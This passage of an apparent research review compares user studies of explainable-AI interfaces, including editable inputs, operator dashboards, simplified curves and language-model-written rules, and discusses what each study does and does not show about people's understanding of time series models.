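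Participants with fixed settings rated their own understanding highest, although they had seen the least. Kölmel and colleagues connect this with the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand a complex system better than they do. The user-controlled group may have realized how much they didn't know when they used the sliders.

Some of the frustration may have come from the sliders. The paper's description of the interface says that moving a slider to the left made a feature more likely to change, except that the leftmost position stopped it from changing, though the section on the weights implies the opposite direction. A clearer control might have been less tiring, so the experiment is better evidence about these sliders than about user control in general.

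### Exploration without a gain

*Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (Bove, 2023), a doctoral thesis, includes a 2022 experiment on car insurance. Eighty people advised a fictional driver about the price a model had calculated for her. Every version of the interface had cards showing how much each piece of information, such as the value of the car, raised or lowered the price.

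Half the participants could also sort the cards and, for any feature, open a page showing the prices for other values. For a numerical feature, the page had a bar chart of up to 20 values, which is equivalent to the software editing that one field up to 20 times in advance.

Participants answered "true", "false" or "don't know" to each of 22 statements. Those who could explore got 14.7 right on average, and the others got 15.1. The 95% range for the difference is about −1.7 to +0.8 statements, so any benefit from exploring was very small on this test. But people who could explore were more satisfied (4.5 versus 4.1 on a six-point scale, p = 0.03).

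Exploration had little chance to help on this test. Participants could see the interface while answering, and many of the statements were about whether a feature affected the price or in which direction, which the basic cards already showed. The bar charts would have been more useful for predicting a new price after a change, but the test didn't include that task.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran by far the largest of these experiments, with 1,296 people for each of three tasks. The tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and to guess a person's profession from a short biography. A linear model assisted the participants.

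The static version coloured the most important fields or words and showed the model's prediction. In the interactive version, participants could also change any of a defendant's seven attributes, or delete words from a biography, and see the new prediction. This version also listed the model's numerical weights, which the static version did not. Some participants had the editor only while they studied five or six training examples, and others kept it for the 20 test cases.

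With 216 people in each condition, the experiment could have detected quite small effects. Even so, interactive explanations didn't make people's decisions significantly more accurate than static ones on any of the tasks. Participants with interactive versions took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the rest. In the two tasks about defendants, they were more likely to say the assistance was useful.

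This is strong evidence about people's decisions but weak evidence about their understanding of the model, because Liu and colleagues measured how often people predicted the real outcome, not the model's output. In the task about release before trial, the model was right only 68.4% of the time on defendants like those in its training data, so someone who could predict its every output and answered accordingly would still have been wrong about almost a third of them.

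In a pilot study with 15 people, some used the editor only when prompted, and others played with it so much that their sessions ran long. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Liu and colleagues then added a video showing an example, and a counter that reminded people to use the editor. Some medical students had run into the same difficulty with the physicians' heartbeat editor, because they had no hypothesis to test.

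Editing may also have drawn people's attention to the wrong features. In the release task, people with interactive versions were more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their own decisions, and less likely to name previous convictions, which predict the outcome better. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues suspect that people used the editor to explore features they already believed mattered, which strengthened those beliefs. This exploratory analysis of survey answers is a reason to look for the problem in other tools, but it does not prove that editing causes it.

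### Information, time or the test

Extra information alone can't explain why editing helped in the admissions experiment, because people who could explore insurance prices or edit defendants' details also saw more of the model than their comparison groups did, and they gained nothing measurable. Still, every gain described here came with extra information, and the one experiment that tried to remove this advantage found no gain from giving people control. The results fit the idea that people need more information to improve but don't always benefit from it.

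Extra time isn't enough either. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the editors spent five minutes longer than the others, about as much extra time as those in the admissions experiment, but didn't make better decisions. Kölmel and colleagues gave everyone the same 30 minutes. Participants in the admissions experiment chose how long to stay, so we can't tell what the static groups would have learned in four more minutes. Those groups may have stopped because they had run out of things to look at.

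The choice of test fits the pattern better. Seven of the 12 admissions questions were about the effect of a change, and practice at editing should help most with questions of that kind. The insurance statements mostly concerned facts already shown on the cards, and the defendant tasks concerned events outside the model. Kölmel and colleagues did ask which change would flip a prediction, but their participants had practised adjusting an algorithm's search rather than changing values.

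This explanation comes from comparing a few experiments that also differ in their models, participants and interfaces, so it needs to be tested directly. The admissions data could provide a first test, but Cheng and colleagues report only the total score. If editing helped only on the seven questions about changes, the likely reason would be practice, while an equal gain on the other five would suggest a broader understanding of the algorithm.

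The gain in the admissions experiment was 14 percentage points, which is outside even the cautious range for the effect of editing in the Bergen experiment. The comparison is rough because the two tests aren't equally hard. The Bergen test also used only unedited curves and relied on memory, and either could have deprived participants of the benefit that people got from editing a form.

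## Other user studies of time series explanations

The experiments with forms and tables can't show how people use explanations of curves. Several studies have tested explanations of time series models with people, including control-room operators, clinicians and students, but without isolating the effect of editing. Some of the aids tested could be shown beside an editable curve.

### Operators in control rooms

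Pulp mill operators watch the Kappa value, which indicates how much lignin remains in the pulp, and usually try to keep it near 30. *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, by Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, describes a dashboard that explains a neural network's forecasts of this value.

They first interviewed and observed ten operators at two Swedish plants. When the process drifted, the operators plotted related sensors over the past eight hours or less. If that didn't reveal the cause, they went back weeks, months or even a year to find a similar situation and see what had worked then.

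To support this kind of search, the dashboard marks a target range of 27 to 32 for the Kappa value and shows the five most similar historical records within that range. The researchers call these records counterfactual explanations, although, like the similar person in the What-If Tool, they are unaltered. A bar chart shows how heavily the model weights each sensor, and a comparison panel plots current and past readings together.

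Five operators tried the dashboard in February 2024. After they explored it for a few minutes, a facilitator helped them answer five questions, such as when the target value was lowest. They then investigated a problematic forecast, suggested how to prevent such problems, and filled in a questionnaire.

All five participants gave 6 out of 7 for understanding the sensor weights, and four gave 6 for understanding the counterfactuals. Four said the two together best helped them understand the predictions. For deciding what to adjust, three chose the counterfactuals alone and one chose both. Nearly all of them used the comparison panel a lot, and some relied mainly on the historical records, regardless of their questionnaire answers.

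The questions tested whether operators could read the charts, not whether they could predict the model's output. Some sensor names were wrong, so the researchers told participants to treat the dashboard as a mock-up. A historical record differs from the present in many sensors at once, so operators can't tell from it which difference would bring the forecast back into range. They could find out with an editor that let them change one sensor's curve at a time, though they still wouldn't know whether the pulp itself would respond.

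If four of five operators prefer something, the share among all operators could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Small trials are much better at finding faults, since a problem that affects a third of operators has an 87% chance of turning up at least once in five sessions. So the operators' complaints are more informative than their preferences. Some were unhappy when the historical data didn't closely match the current readings, and they wanted to know more about each record, such as its date and any outside events that had affected the process.

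An overlapping team tested a similar dashboard with 14 operators from pulp production and mining. In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined ratings and interviews with forward simulation. For the simulation, they covered the model's forecast with a sheet of paper, left the explanations visible, and asked the operator to point to where the forecast would go.

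Only four of the 13 operators in this result used the explanations to predict the forecast. The others read the sensors they normally rely on and worked out where the process was heading. (The paper's group sizes don't add up. It lists six pulp operators and eight from mining, but reports this result for seven and six.)

That is sensible when running a plant, but it undermines the test, because an operator can match an accurate model's forecasts without understanding the model. Brorsson and colleagues recommend that future tests balance correct and incorrect forecasts, as Hase and Bansal did. They report no accuracy figures, so we can't tell whether the four who used the explanations predicted any better.

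The interviews were more productive. All eight mining operators struggled to find what they needed during the simulation, and only follow-up questions revealed that the screen lacked sensors they normally use. Thinking aloud also exposed large gaps in how operators who knew little about AI understood the sensor weights. The five operators in the other trial all rated their understanding of such weights highly, but people can't report a misunderstanding they haven't noticed.

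### Who benefits from explained forecasts

In *TSFeatLIME*, Ma, McAreavey and Liu (2025) tested explanations of forecasts in an online study with 160 people. Their method generates altered versions of a series, runs the forecasting model on them, and fits a simpler model to the results, taking into account how far each version is from the original. The study compared how well people in a treatment group and a control group could predict changes in the forecasting model's output.

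The explanations were significantly more effective for participants without a computer science background. Computer scientists may have been able to work out for themselves what the explanations supplied, or they may have already scored well and had less room to improve. The other participants gained more but did not necessarily end up understanding the model better than the computer scientists. Still, the difference suggests that the Bergen result, which came from informatics researchers and students, may not apply to everyone.

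In another study of forecasts, Eini Porat and colleagues tested whether a well-chosen set of examples teaches people how a model behaves. The more experienced participants gained more. The researchers' software scores stretches of a series for features such as strong trends and sudden changes, then picks high-scoring stretches that differ from one another. The test used a deliberately simple model, which predicted that a share price would stay close to its last value.

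The 103 participants saw six examples, chosen either by this software or by ProtoDash, a general method for selecting prototypes. They then answered four questions by picking the model's forecast from three options. The groups scored 77% and 68%, well above the 33% expected from guessing, but the difference between them could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Both groups did well on two of the questions, and nearly all of the gap came from the other two. Graduate students benefited more than undergraduates, perhaps because they had more practice at reading graphs.

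The researchers also showed three intensive-care clinicians sets of examples from a model that predicts heart rate. One clinician noticed that the model gave extra weight to the three most recent readings, which matched a setting in the model. The researchers could check this observation, which makes it more valuable than a rating. The clinicians called the model good and trustworthy whichever examples they saw, even randomly chosen ones that taught them very little. They also wanted to know which inputs had mattered for individual predictions.

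### Curves made of a few straight lines

A long, jagged curve gives people more to look at than they can use. One remedy is to keep only some of its points and join them with straight lines. Marti-Perez and colleagues evaluate such simplified curves with two measures:

- Complexity is the share of the original time points that the simplified curve keeps.
- Loyalty is the share of series that the classifier puts in the same class before and after simplification.

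Keeping the first, third, fifth and sixth values of the toy weekday (0.2, 0.1, 0.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7) gives (0.2, 0.1, 0.0, 0.45, 0.9, 0.7). The complexity is 4/6 (about 0.67), and the weekend probability stays at 0.17. Keeping only the two ends gives a straight line, (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7), with a complexity of 0.33. Its weekend probability is 0.31, so the classifier still labels it a weekday and the simplification counts as loyal. But the low values at the start have been replaced by a steady rise, and a viewer might conclude that the classifier relies on that rise.

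On other days, the same simplification changes the class. The day (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7) has a weekend probability of 0.37. Replacing it with a straight line between its first and last values raises the average of the first three values to 0.86 and the weekend probability to 0.81. If these two days were the whole dataset, the loyalty of single-line simplification would be 50%.

Loyalty can also look high just because one class is common. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 engine recordings normal, and simplification makes it label all 100 normal. The loyalty is 90%, although the simplified curves have lost everything that marked an abnormal engine. Marti-Perez and colleagues therefore also use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

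kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

They compare four algorithms. Ramer–Douglas–Peucker starts with a line between the two ends of the series and finds the point farthest from it. If that point is farther than a set tolerance, the algorithm keeps it and repeats the process on both sides. Optimal Simplification minimises the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each segment. It did slightly better on average, but its running time grows with the cube of the series length, so doubling the length makes it take about eight times as long.

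On 28 datasets with fewer than 200 time points per series, Optimal Simplification needed an average of 22% of the points to reach 95% loyalty. The Chinatown pedestrian counts needed about seven segments instead of 23. A dataset of face outlines needed 61 out of 130, so its simplified series were still complex.

A simplified curve can keep its class and still lie very close to the decision boundary. Røkholt (2026), in *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI in Industry*, a master's thesis on electric car charging from the Bergen project, uses a variant that guards against this. It minimises

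α × squared error + β × number of segments + γ × (1 − R)

where R is the probability that the simplified curve keeps its class after small random disturbances. The weights α, β and γ set the balance between accuracy, simplicity and stability.

Marti-Perez and colleagues first tested simplified curves on a language model. They gave GPT-4.1 four simplified prototypes from each class and had it classify new simplified series. Its best accuracy averaged 82%, with curves that kept 39% of their points. On most datasets it did worse with either much simpler curves or the full ones.

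According to Røkholt, a later version of the paper replaced this with a forward simulation test on people and found that simplified series can make a classifier's output easier to predict than the original series do. Røkholt's own experiment again used language models, and Røkholt warns that they are limited as stand-ins for human learners.

Simplification might also make editing easier. A Chinatown day with seven segments has eight corners to drag instead of 24 points, and moving a corner reshapes the segments on both sides. But simplifying a series already alters it. In the toy example, the probability is 0.17 for the original series and 0.31 for the single line. A user who starts from the line has to compare each edit with 0.31, or part of the simplification's effect will look like an effect of the edit.

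### Explanations in words

Text can state directly what separates the classes, which a simplified curve leaves the user to work out. *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models* (Pourghasem, 2025) used a language model to turn attribution scores into short explanations of why a classifier had labelled sensor recordings as walking, sitting or another activity. Twelve people, three of whom were familiar with explanation methods, rated these texts above ones made from a fixed template. Most preferred text and plots together.

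The ratings don't measure whether anyone could predict the classifier's output. Fluent text can also be wrong. During development, the language model sometimes treated attribution scores as sensor readings and described movements that the scores couldn't reveal, so Pourghasem had to instruct it not to infer movements. Readers also couldn't ask questions about an explanation they doubted.

*LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations* (Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether written rules help people predict a classifier's output. The study gave GPT-5.1 three prototypes from each class, labelled by the classifier, and had it describe the differences in short rules. In the rules for the Chinatown dataset, one class starts clearly above zero and then drops, while the other stays close to zero throughout the early part.

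Twenty computer science graduate students and people with similar training each did two tasks, one on Chinatown and one on the ECG200 heartbeats. They had rules for one task and only prototypes for the other, and the researchers varied the order. In each task, participants predicted the classifier's labels for ten new series and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The Chinatown confidence figures below are calculated from the overall averages.

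| Dataset | Aid | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | Prototypes | 79.8% | 3.1 |
| Chinatown | Prototypes and rules | 93.0% | 3.8 |
| ECG200 | Prototypes | 77.0% | 2.7 |
| ECG200 | Prototypes and rules | 79.3% | 4.1 |

Overall, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 86.1% with rules. Thirteen people did better on the task with rules, four did equally well and three did worse (p = 0.017). Nearly all of the gain came from Chinatown. People who had rules for Chinatown scored 16 points higher there than on ECG200, while those who had rules for ECG200 scored about the same on both.

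The evidence that rules help on Chinatown but not on ECG200 is weaker than it looks, because only ten people had each combination of dataset and aid. Even if everyone in a group had the same ability, the 95% range for the gain would be about 4 to 23 points on Chinatown and −9 to +14 on ECG200. These ranges overlap, so rules could have helped just as much on ECG200.

Still, there is good reason to expect a difference. With the Chinatown rules, the reader looks at one part of the curve, where the level and the size of the drop are usually enough to identify the class. With the ECG200 rules, the reader has to judge how fast the curve recovers after an early valley and whether it later rises or drifts down. A heartbeat can recover slowly, as in one class, and then drift down, as in the other, and the rules don't specify which feature counts more. Each extra judgement also adds a chance of error.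 If a reader gets each judgement right nine times in ten, a rule that needs three of them works only about 73% of the time.

With prototypes alone, people were more confident on Chinatown, where they were also slightly more accurate. More worryingly, with rules they were more confident on ECG200, where their accuracy was almost 14 points lower. Written rules give people a procedure to follow, and following it can feel like understanding. Words such as "sharp" and "often" also make it easy to find a match, because almost any heartbeat has a rise that someone could call sharp. In interviews, participants complained that the rules were vague in borderline cases, but their average confidence was high. Baer and colleagues likewise found that self-ratings could be a poor guide to accuracy.

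Participants who were used to reading time series plots tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.51), while experience with machine learning was barely correlated with scores (0.09). With only 20 participants, both figures are very uncertain. But if experience with reading plots is what matters, a computer science degree is a poor predictor of who will need help with an explanation.

The researchers had first screened the rules on a language model and gave participants the best of three versions, so a tool that generated rules once might do worse. In the screening, the language model scored 38% on UMD, an artificial dataset, from prototypes alone and 92% from rules, whereas people who saw the original prototypes in the simplification study scored 96%. Rules that greatly help a language model may therefore be of almost no use to a person. In the simplification study, accuracy on Chinatown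 with prototypes was only 66%, compared with about 80% in this study and in the Bergen experiment. This gap is as large as the gain from rules, so scores from different studies aren't comparable.

The rules may also describe visible differences between the classes that the classifier doesn't use, because GPT-5.1 saw only the prototypes and their labels. Forward simulation can't expose this weakness, but a user with an editor could test such a rule and reject it, as with the suspicion about busy evenings. Written rules could also give users something to test when they have no hypothesis of their own. Martí-Pérez and colleagues did not let participants edit the curves, so their study can't show whether people would check a rule they already felt confident about.
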